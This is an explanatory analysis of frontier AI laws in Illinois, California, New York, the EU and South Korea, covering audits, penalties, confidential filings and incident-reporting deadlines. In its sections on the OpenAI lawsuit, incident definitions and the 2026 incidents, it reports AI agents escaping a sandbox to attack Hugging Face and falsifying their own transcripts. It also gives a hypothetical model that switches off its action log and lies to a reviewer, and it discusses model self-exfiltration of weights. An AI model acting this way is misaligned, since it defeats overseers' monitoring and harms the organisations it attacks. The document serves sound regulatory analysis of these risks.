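From 1 January 2028, Illinois requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's section on frameworks and transparency. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days before this duty begins. For example, a frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029 and must have an auditor from 1 April. The 90 days apply only to the audit, so its framework is still due on 1 January.

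The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. Once the auditor delivers its report, the developer has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

The auditor must determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, the reasons for them and how to prevent them. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority to ensure it. The audit covers several duties:

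- following the framework and reviewing it each year;
- publishing changes and transparency reports on time;
- sending the state summaries of risks from internal use;
- avoiding misleading statements and unjustified redactions.

Like the compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act, the Illinois audit doesn't test whether the framework is any good. A developer might promise extra safeguards only if a model can design a new pathogen without human help. An auditor could confirm that the developer ran the tests and that the model fell short, even if many biologists thought the threshold far too high. The audit also doesn't cover incident reports or whistleblower protections, which are in other sections of the Act. An auditor might look at how a company responds to incidents, because the framework must describe that, but would not have to check whether each report reached the state on time.

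The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. Probably few firms qualify, and one that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, even with a fixed fee.

Auditors may see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. Developers can restrict note-taking and require auditors to read the materials on the premises. These restrictions protect trade secrets but could make it harder for an auditor to check complicated test results.

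State officials have less access than the auditor. If they ask for the audit report, the developer may still make the permitted redactions. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain some, perhaps through an investigation. The developer must keep an unredacted copy while a frontier model is in use and for five years afterwards.

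California considered a similar requirement. The draft that CalMatters described would have required yearly audits starting in 2030, and the auditor would have sent a summary directly to the attorney general. In Illinois, the developer publishes the summary of its own audit, but readers can compare it with the redacted report.

### Penalties

In each state, only the attorney general can sue for a breach of the publication duties. The grounds for suing a developer include failing to publish a compliant document, making a prohibited misleading statement and failing to comply with its own framework. In Illinois, they also include failing to have the required audit.

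California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation but allow up to $3 million for each later one. In all three states, the amount depends on how severe the violation is.

Suppose a large developer skips a safeguard that its framework requires, claims to have followed the framework, and leaves the assessment out of its transparency report. These could count as three violations, with a maximum penalty of $3 million in California. In New York or Illinois, the maximum would be $7 million if the second and third counted as later violations, though a court might treat all three as first violations in a single case. Unlike the July bill in Congress, the state laws don't treat each day a document is missing as a separate violation.

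A $7 million penalty is 0.035 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The EU's maximum, 3 per cent of turnover, would be about 85 times as much. A large developer is therefore more likely to worry about its reputation, and about the documents it would have to hand over in a lawsuit, than about the $7 million.

These penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish a transparency report, but none of the three laws sets a penalty if it doesn't. California's attorney general might be able to act against such a developer under the state's unfair competition law, which also covers business practices that break other laws.

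### OpenAI and the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

No California agency is responsible for checking whether companies follow their published frameworks, and outside groups have done most of that work so far. In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, an AI watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two documents at the centre of the dispute, OpenAI's safety framework (the Preparedness Framework) and the system card it released with the model. The table compares them with the relevant requirements of SB 53.

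| Requirement | OpenAI's documents | What the critics dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The framework has a "high" category for cybersecurity, and OpenAI placed the model in it | Nothing |
| Safeguards based on assessments | The framework calls for special safeguards at that level | Whether this model needed them |
| Results of assessments | OpenAI found no long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and expert judgement | Whether such tests can establish that |
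| Updates to the framework | OpenAI explained its intended meaning in the system card | Whether it should have clarified the framework before the release |

Both documents therefore covered subjects that SB 53 requires, and the dispute was over whether OpenAI had followed them. The special safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project argued that these safeguards became mandatory once OpenAI rated the model's cyber risk as high, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

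OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the system card clarified it. Its internal Safety Advisory Group had agreed that the model lacked this autonomy. The company said it was confident it complied with SB 53.

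Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also questioned the finding on autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxies while it develops better tests.

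Ambiguity may help OpenAI less than its reply suggests. If the company honestly and reasonably believed that it had followed its framework, its statements about compliance would probably be protected. But a court would still have to decide what the framework required when OpenAI released the model. A good-faith mistake about that is not a defence, though it could reduce the penalty. If the explanation in the system card materially changed the framework, OpenAI would also have had to publish a modified version and a justification within 30 days.

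OpenAI could have made the more basic argument that GPT-5.3-Codex was not a frontier model, but it doesn't appear to have done so. The model was not among the three that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 operations, though that list is probably incomplete. The Midas Project could not have checked such an argument, because the system card doesn't have to disclose training compute.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of a company, which must only adopt a safety plan of its choice, change it when necessary, and not break it or lie about it. The dispute shows that even these requirements can be hard to enforce when the company writes the plan and decides how to test for the conditions in it. An auditor like those Illinois will require could examine the internal tests and any earlier discussion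 of the wording, which outsiders can't see.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office is not known to have acted on the complaint.

Employees may be better placed than watchdog groups to notice a breach. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they have reasonable cause to report a violation to the attorney general and do so. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer with no safety role would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

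### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI over a different matter. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Bonta announced a formal investigation in August. His office served a subpoena on the company at the end of September and was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

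Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the loss of control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

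These allegations overlap with SB 53, which requires a framework to explain how a developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law also bars large developers from misleading the public about how they manage catastrophic risk. Its duty to publish a transparency report would not have applied to OpenAI's unreleased experimental models. But the complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

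Bonta had practical reasons to prefer those laws. The state is seeking a court order to change how a company tests its models, and SB 53 provides for civil penalties but not for such an order. Its framework duties also concern catastrophic risk, so the state would have had to connect the attack to a foreseeable risk of harm on that scale. SB 53 could still matter because the unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 itself.

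## Confidential filings with regulators

Developers of large models also send regulators documents that the public sees only in part or not at all. The most detailed is the Model Report, which signatories of the EU's Code of Practice write for each model they release. California collects summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, and New York and Illinois will do the same. South Korea requires developers to submit the results of their safety work, though its science ministry was still drafting the detailed rules in August 2026.

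### The framework sent to the AI Office

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework explaining how it assesses and limits systemic risk. The signatory must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before placing that model on the market. It must give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework.

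The company in the earlier example starts its run on 1 March 2027 and releases the model on 1 September. If it notifies the Commission on 14 March, the last permitted day, it must approve its framework by 11 April and send it by 16 April, while the model is still in training. The two-week limit would set the deadline only if the company released the model within six weeks of notifying.

Notifying the Commission early brings the framework deadline forward. A provider that gives notice 16 days before training starts has to approve its framework by day 12 of the run. A company without a framework therefore has a small incentive to take the full two weeks allowed for notification.

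In the framework, the company must describe when it runs quick tests during development, and it can tie these points to amounts of training compute. It must also list the risk tiers it uses to decide whether a model is acceptable and the safeguards each tier would require. For each risk, the company estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far. These estimates could warn the AI Office about models the company has not yet started to train.

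Signatories choose their own tiers, and the AI Office does not have to approve a framework before they use it. At least once a year after release, the signatory assesses whether the framework is still adequate and records any failures to follow it. It must send the AI Office any updated framework, with a log of the changes, but the Code does not require it to send the assessment, so the Office might have to ask to learn of a failure.

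### What goes in a Model Report

The Model Report applies the framework to a particular model. A signatory can cover several models in one report if their assessments make sense only together.

| Subject | What the signatory provides |
|---|---|
| The model | Architecture, capabilities, training method and data, versions, expected uses, and the principles it is meant to follow |
| The decision to proceed | A detailed case that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that case would fail |
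| Test results | All results relevant to systemic risk, how the company ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each |
| Safeguards | Safety measures and their limitations, security measures, and the attackers they are meant to stop |
| Plans | How the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, and how later models may differ |
| Outside reviews | Available reports from independent evaluators, or a justification for not using any |
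| Wider changes | Developments that affect systemic risk, such as more efficient training methods or model reasoning that people find harder to read |

The random samples let the AI Office check what a score means. Suppose a company reports that its model failed 95 per cent of a set of biology tasks. The Office might find from the samples that the model refused to answer, in which case the test measured refusals rather than knowledge. Because the samples are random, the company can't pick the most flattering ones. The Office can also ask for more.

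A California transparency report might cover the same tests in one paragraph. The Code does not list training compute among the Model Report's contents, but the AI Office should already have an estimate from the notification.

Small and medium-sized companies may provide less detail. Signatories can redact the AI Office's copy only where national security laws require it. An American company might therefore have to withhold test results that the US government has classified, even if they concern the model's most dangerous abilities.

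### Late reports and updates

The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the model is placed on the market. A signatory can therefore send it on release day, too late for officials to read it before customers start using the model. The Commission could still investigate and restrict the model afterwards, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded if the signatory had released the weights.

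A signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The signatory must still send an interim report without delay, which gives its reasons for accepting the risks and describes any wider changes. In the example, the full report could arrive as late as 22 September. Until then, the Office would have the company's reasons for releasing the model but not necessarily the test results behind them.

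Signatories must update a report when they have reasonable grounds to think their case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Possible grounds include a serious incident, further training, or giving the model new tools. If a signatory deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version, and then has five business days to send the update. A signatory that approved the updated report and released the new version on Monday 4 October 2027 could send the report as late as 11 October.

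A signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, a reference model that meets the Code's criteria.

In November 2026, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. Signatories are supposed to cover both subjects in their Model Reports where relevant. Those Model Reports may have lacked enough detail, or some of the models involved, such as the unreleased ones behind the Hugging Face attack, may not have had one.

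### What the public sees of the EU documents

Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A Model Report summary must describe the assessment results and the safeguards in general terms. Signatories need not publish one if the model is about as safe as a suitable reference model, or safer.

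This matters less for large developers whose models pass 10^26 FLOP, because the American state laws require them to publish similar information. It matters more for a model trained with, say, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which the EU presumes to have systemic risk but which falls below the thresholds in the American states and South Korea. If its provider decided a summary was unnecessary, the public might see no safety report on it.

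The AI Office must handle the full documents under the AI Act's confidentiality rules. Under the Code, a company's plans are also subject to change, so a company could drop a project it had described to the Office without breaking a promise.

### Providers that have not signed the Code

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a European Commission page, also lists Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI as signatories. It does not list Meta or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

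In its guidelines, the European Commission expects providers that do not adhere to the Code to report their measures and explain how they satisfy the AI Act. It suggests a gap analysis, which compares a company's measures with those in the Code. For example, a company that did not provide random test samples might instead point to the access it gives an independent evaluator to its complete test logs. The Commission says providers submit these explanations through EU SEND.

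The Commission's guidelines set no deadline for this report. The AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, but a company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it doesn't have to submit a safety report on release day. The Commission expects "proactive reporting" from all these providers, but its guidelines are not binding.

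These companies can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. A signatory has to send its Model Report without being asked, but the Office may have to know which information to request from a non-signatory such as Meta.

### California's summaries of internal use

A Model Report is due when a company places a model on the market, so a company that keeps a model for its own researchers may never have to write one. California's SB 53 covers this case by requiring large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models.

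According to the California Legislature's analysis, developers normally report every three months but may follow another reasonable schedule. The commentary *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* quotes the rule as allowing a schedule "specified by the large frontier developer", so the developer does not need the state's agreement. It could choose to report every six months, and the state would have to argue that this was unreasonable.

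Models can cause harm before customers have access to them. A company might use a new model to write its software, run experiments or monitor other models, which could require access to systems that customers can't reach. If the model bypassed the company's controls, it could damage those systems or help someone steal its weights. The transparency report would come too late to warn officials.

In the example, staff start using the model on 1 June 2027. If the company files on the first day of each quarter and has assessed the risks by then, its 1 July summary will reach the state two months before customers get the model. If staff had started on 2 July, the next summary would be due on 1 October, a month after release. If the company never released the model, SB 53 would probably require no regular reports on its risks other than these summaries.

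How useful the summaries are depends on what the company has assessed. SB 53 does not list what a summary must contain, so a company need not tell the state how many copies of a model it runs, what those copies do or how much compute it used for training. A company that carried out no assessment during a quarter might have nothing to summarise, but skipping an assessment it promised in its framework would be a violation.

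SB 53 also does not define "internal use". A company might argue that testing a model is different from using it, and leave out experiments like the ones that led to the Hugging Face attack. That would be hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose, since a model can also escape its controls during testing. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned the models involved.

The Office of Emergency Services cannot order a company to stop using a model because of a worrying summary, but the attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to send one. Sidley's copy of SB 53 describes a confidential system for submitting the summaries, which are exempt from public records requests. Outsiders therefore can't compare what a company tells the state with what it later publishes.

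From 1 January 2027, New York will require similar summaries. They will go to the new office in its Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The text quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* refers to an alternative schedule that is "requested", not "specified", which suggests that New York's developers will not be able to set a timetable alone.

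In Illinois, the summaries will go to the state's emergency management agency, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Filing probably also starts on 1 January 2027, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives a later date, 1 January 2028, only for the framework and audit duties. A developer could presumably send the same summary to all three states.

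### Ownership statements in New York and Illinois

Unlike California, New York and Illinois will also require large frontier developers to file a statement identifying themselves and their owners. From 1 January 2027, these developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement on file there. A company that trains its model elsewhere but sells access to customers in New York would need to file in New York.

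The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists the contents:

- every name under which the company does business;
- the addresses of its main office and its offices in New York;
- its significant owners;
- three contacts who can answer questions from officials.

A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company has to list only owners of 50 per cent or more. A private lab would therefore have to name an investment fund that owned 12 per cent of it, but would not have to after listing on a stock market. US securities law generally makes holders of more than 5 per cent of a listed company disclose their stakes anyway, so the public would lose little information.

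New York's statement lasts two years, but the company must renew it sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. The Illinois statement contains similar information, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Carahsoft, a technology vendor that summarises the Act, says companies must renew the Illinois statement every year or after a material change.

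Both states can charge $1,000 a day for a missing statement or uncorrected false information. A year's delay would cost $365,000, or 0.07 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. A company could not avoid the fees by failing to file, because both states can claim the unpaid amount.

In New York, large frontier developers will share the cost of running the new office. The law calls for "pro rata" shares but does not specify whether they depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. If the office cost $6 million a year and eight companies paid equal shares, each would owe $750,000 a year, about twice what the daily penalty would total over a year. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the fee in Illinois is also unspecified.

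The statements help a regulator work out which companies the law covers, but they contain nothing about a model's abilities or training compute. New York must publish a list of the companies that have filed. Because every company on it must have at least started a run above 10^26 operations, the list will indirectly show the public which companies have done so. It won't show which model each company was training or when the run passed the threshold. The law keeps contact details off the list but does not expressly exclude the owners' names, so the office might publish those too.

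### South Korea's safety results

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, operators must send the science ministry results that cover how they assess and reduce risks and how they monitor and respond to safety incidents. *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), by the law firm Shin & Kim, explains that the Act covers both companies that develop AI and companies that use it in their own products or services.

The ministry took public comment on a draft of the decree that sets the technical details from 12 November to 22 December 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. Under the decree, a system must pass 10^26 FLOP, use the most advanced technology, and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights before its operator has to submit anything. An operator above the compute threshold could therefore submit nothing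 and argue that its system does not meet the other conditions. An EU provider making a similar argument would still have to notify the Commission.

According to Shin & Kim, the Act's rules apply when a company provides an AI system. On that reading, a model used only internally would probably fall outside the duty, and the ministry would have no equivalent of California's summaries.

The Act does not set a date for the first submission or an interval for later ones, and leaves the details to a ministerial notice. The notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when the Business Software Alliance (2026), an industry group, asked the ministry to postpone it until the government had finished revising the Act. Operators have therefore had to prepare their safety work without knowing exactly how the ministry will want them to report it.

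Because of the grace period, fines should not begin before 22 January 2027. After that, if a company's safety results were missing, the ministry would first order it to correct the problem, and could fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000) only if it ignored the order.

### Which filings arrive before release

The AI Office receives a signatory's EU framework before the signatory releases its first model with systemic risk. Regulators may also receive the ownership statements before release, especially if a company develops the model in New York or Illinois or already operates another one there. Only the internal-use summaries are likely to give a regulator an assessment of a particular model before its public release, and only if the filing date falls between the assessment and the release.

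| Filing | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Main contents | Secrecy | Before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU framework | AI Office | Notification of a model by a Code signatory | Approval within 4 weeks of notification and at least 2 weeks before release; access 5 business days later | Risk tiers, safeguards, forecasts | Unredacted for the Office; public summary if necessary | Yes |
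| EU Model Report | AI Office | Placing a model on the market | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Test results, safeguards, case for release | Almost unredacted for the Office; public summary if necessary | Not necessarily |
| Report from a provider outside the Code | AI Office | Duties under the AI Act | None specified | Measures taken, ideally compared with the Code | Confidential | Not necessarily |
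| Internal-use summaries | Emergency agencies in California and Illinois; financial services department in New York | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Normally every 3 months | Summary of the assessment | Confidential in California | Often |
| New York ownership statement | Financial services department | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Before the activity; renewed every 2 years or after certain changes | Identity, owners, contacts | Public list of filers, without contact details | Sometimes |
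| Illinois ownership statement | Emergency management agency | Same as New York | Before the activity; renewed yearly or after a material change | Similar to New York | LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes exemptions from public records requests for specified information | Sometimes |
| South Korean safety results | Science ministry | Providing a system that meets the compute, technology and risk conditions | Not settled as of August 2026 | Risk assessment and reduction, incident response | No duty to publish | Unclear |

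## Reporting incidents

A developer whose training run crosses a compute threshold must also report certain incidents to the authorities. The EU and US state thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and the reporting deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days. The definitions of a reportable incident also differ, so a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice must report the theft of model weights within five days, but the same theft may not have to be reported under the state laws.

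### The deadlines and what starts them

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act sets no deadlines in days, but the Code of Practice does for its signatories, according to METR's summary. The California deadlines below come from Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, New York's from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Illinois's from Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

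| Regime | Event | Deadline | What starts the clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Signatory becomes aware that its model was involved | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | AI Office |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days | Same | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same | AI Office |
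| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
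| All three states | Critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Developer discovers the danger | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

Suppose a frontier model escapes its operator's control on 1 March 2027 and switches off equipment at a clinic, and a patient dies. At noon on 3 March, the developer receives logs that point to its model. Its engineers confirm the cause on 10 March.

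In New York and Illinois, the report is due at noon on 6 March, because the logs were probably enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. Under the EU Code, it is due on 13 March. In California, the deadline is 18 March if the company "discovered" the incident when it read the logs. The company could argue that it discovered the incident only when its engineers confirmed the cause, which would give it until 25 March. A test based on reasonable belief makes it harder for a company to delay its report by keeping an investigation open.

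The 24-hour deadline applies only if there is still a danger. If the model still controlled equipment at other clinics, the company would have to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours of discovering that. New York would also require the 72-hour report. California makes its 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour one, which leaves some doubt about whether a company that has warned the police must also report to the Office of Emergency Services.

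### What a report contains and who reads it

A state report can be very short. California's reporting form has four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) lists the same four. In all three states, a developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't authorize the Office of Emergency Services to require a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

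The EU Code requires much more than the states, each of which might receive only a few sentences about an incident. The first report under the Code covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the signatory's response. Until the incident is resolved, the signatory must send an updated report at least every four weeks. A final report, with an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns the signatory has found in its monitoring, is due within 60 days of resolution. If the developer in the clinic example sent its first report on 13 March, its updates would be due by 10 April and 8 May. If it resolved the incident on 20 May, its final report would be due by 19 July.

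The public sees almost none of what developers report. Developers can file confidentially in California, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and California and Illinois exempt the reports from public records requests. Officials will instead publish anonymised annual summaries, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If there are only one or two incidents in a year, officials can't say much about them without identifying the companies.

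State officials may pass reports to the federal government and to other agencies in their state. LawAI notes that California's law doesn't let officials share reports with other developers exposed to the same failure. None of the regimes requires developers to notify organisations harmed by their models.

### What counts as an incident

The three states use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

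- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

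In the EU, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a user died after following a chatbot's wrong medical advice, a signatory would have ten days to report it in the EU. The states would probably not require a report, since nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, and one death is far below the catastrophic level.

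Researchers haven't agreed on what an AI "incident" is either, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The paper uses the word for both harmful events and near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't. The laws mostly cover harmful events. The main exception is the states' category for deception, which doesn't require anyone to be harmed.

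The states require a frontier developer to report only incidents involving a frontier model. If one of its models trained with 6 × 10^25 operations injures someone, the states encourage a report but don't require it. LawAI recommends extending the duty to all of a frontier developer's foundation models.

### Whether the EU definition fits models

The AI Act distinguishes between an AI model, essentially a set of weights, and an AI system, a usable product built around a model. The original proposal regulated only systems. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but did not change the definition of a serious incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the definition therefore fits models badly.

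Cyberattacks are the clearest example of the problem. Suppose a model breaks into a company's servers and copies files. Nobody dies, and the servers are not critical infrastructure. The attack might violate fundamental rights if the files contain personal data, but otherwise the only category it could fall under is serious harm to property. Herbosch notes that lawyers seem to read "property" here as physical objects, which copying files doesn't damage. On that reading, the provider would not have to report the attack unless it violated fundamental rights.

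The European Commission interprets "serious incidents" to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure (paragraph 103 of its guidelines). Its examples are cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters, in which someone, or the model itself, copies them out of a secure environment. The Code sets a five-day reporting deadline for a similar category of incidents.

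Herbosch finds this interpretation persuasive. Incident reports are meant to inform the AI Office about systemic risks, and the EU's Court of Justice considers a provision's purpose and context as well as its wording. The word "self-exfiltration" also implies that a model can be both the attacker and the target.

The Act lists specific outcomes, and a cybersecurity breach isn't one of them. A court can use a law's purpose to choose between two meanings of "property", but adding a new category is closer to amending the law, and judges may be reluctant to do that when a company faces a fine. The guidelines aren't binding, and neither they nor the Code explains precisely when a breach is "serious". The Act's narrower wording matters less for OpenAI or Anthropic, which have signed the Code, than for a company such as Meta, which could rely on it.

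### Stolen weights, with nobody hurt

Suppose an intruder copies a frontier model's weights on 1 March 2027. The developer notices unusual network traffic on 8 March and confirms the theft on 12 March. As far as anyone knows, the thief has not used the model.

A signatory of the EU Code would have to report by 17 March, or by 13 March if it had already learned of the theft from the traffic. It would then have to send an update every four weeks until it resolved the incident. Resolving it could take a long time, because even after repairing its security, the company couldn't be sure of recovering every copy of the weights. A provider that hasn't signed the Code could argue that the theft caused none of the harms listed in the Act, though the Commission would disagree.

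No state would require a report, because the theft has not resulted in death or bodily injury. The catastrophic-risk category covers losses above $1 billion, including intangible property in Illinois, but the theft doesn't qualify whatever the weights are worth, because the harm must come from something the model does and here a human stole the weights. If the model had copied its own weights to an outside server, a state could argue that the model had evaded control and caused a billion-dollar loss. The developer could reply that it still had its copy and had lost nothing.

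Suppose that on 1 June someone uses the stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. If the developer learns that day that its model was involved, its reports are due on 4 June in New York and Illinois and on 16 June in California. Even the earlier date is 84 days after the developer confirmed the theft. The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act would have required a report of the theft itself.

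### A model that deceives its developer

A different example has the opposite result. A developer's staff use a frontier model to write software. On 3 May 2027, an engineer discovers that the model switched off a log of its actions, then told a reviewer that the log was running. The model wasn't being tested, and no harm followed.

The incident clearly meets most of the states' conditions, because the model used deception to avoid its developer's monitoring and did so outside an evaluation. The remaining condition is that its behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer could say that a missing log on a routine coding task has nothing to do with 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A regulator could answer that a model that deceives its developer about monitoring might do the same during more dangerous work, when the log would be the developer's best chance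 of noticing a problem. LawAI considers this a judgement that a developer "cannot make with confidence".

The uncertainty also affects the deadline. Suppose the company reviews the case and decides on 24 May that the risk has materially increased. In California, it could claim it discovered a critical safety incident only that day, so its report would be due on 8 June. In New York or Illinois, a regulator could argue that the facts known on 3 May were enough for a reasonable belief, so the report would have been due on 6 May.

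The EU Code probably doesn't require an incident report in this case. Nobody was harmed, and switching off one log is unlikely to count as a serious cybersecurity breach unless the log protected something important, such as the model's weights. The Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk that companies must assess, but its incident deadlines apply only after a serious breach or certain kinds of harm. The developer might still have to update its Model Report if the discovery undermined its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

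### The incidents of 2026

AI agents caused several real incidents in 2026, when the EU and California duties were in force but New York's and Illinois's were not.

| Incident | Duty to report in California | Duty to report in the EU | Whom the developer told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July | None, according to a state official | Probably, under the Code | The Commission, before the public |
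| Anthropic models break into three organisations' systems | None apparent | Possibly, under the Code | The Commission, before the public |
| OpenAI agents flood RubyGems, May | None apparent | Doubtful | Did not report to the AI Office |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal, June | None apparent | Uncertain | Australia in September; it has not said whether it told the AI Office |
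| Anthropic model submits visa applications, May and August | None apparent | None apparent | The US government |

The Hugging Face attack involved about 1,200 agents, of which 700 joined the attack itself, according to Mission Local. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* had reached the same conclusion in July.

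The attack injured nobody and isn't known to have caused anything close to $1 billion in damage. It came closest to the category for deception, because some of the agents falsified their own transcripts. The exception for evaluations might not have helped OpenAI, since the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could have argued that the behaviour didn't demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Public data doesn't confirm whether the main model involved was trained with more than 10^26 operations. If it wasn't, OpenAI had no duty in California to report that model's actions.

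Foo (2026) reported on 31 July that Commission officials said both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before making them public. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, consider it unclear whether OpenAI was required to inform the Commission, partly because the definition is disputed.

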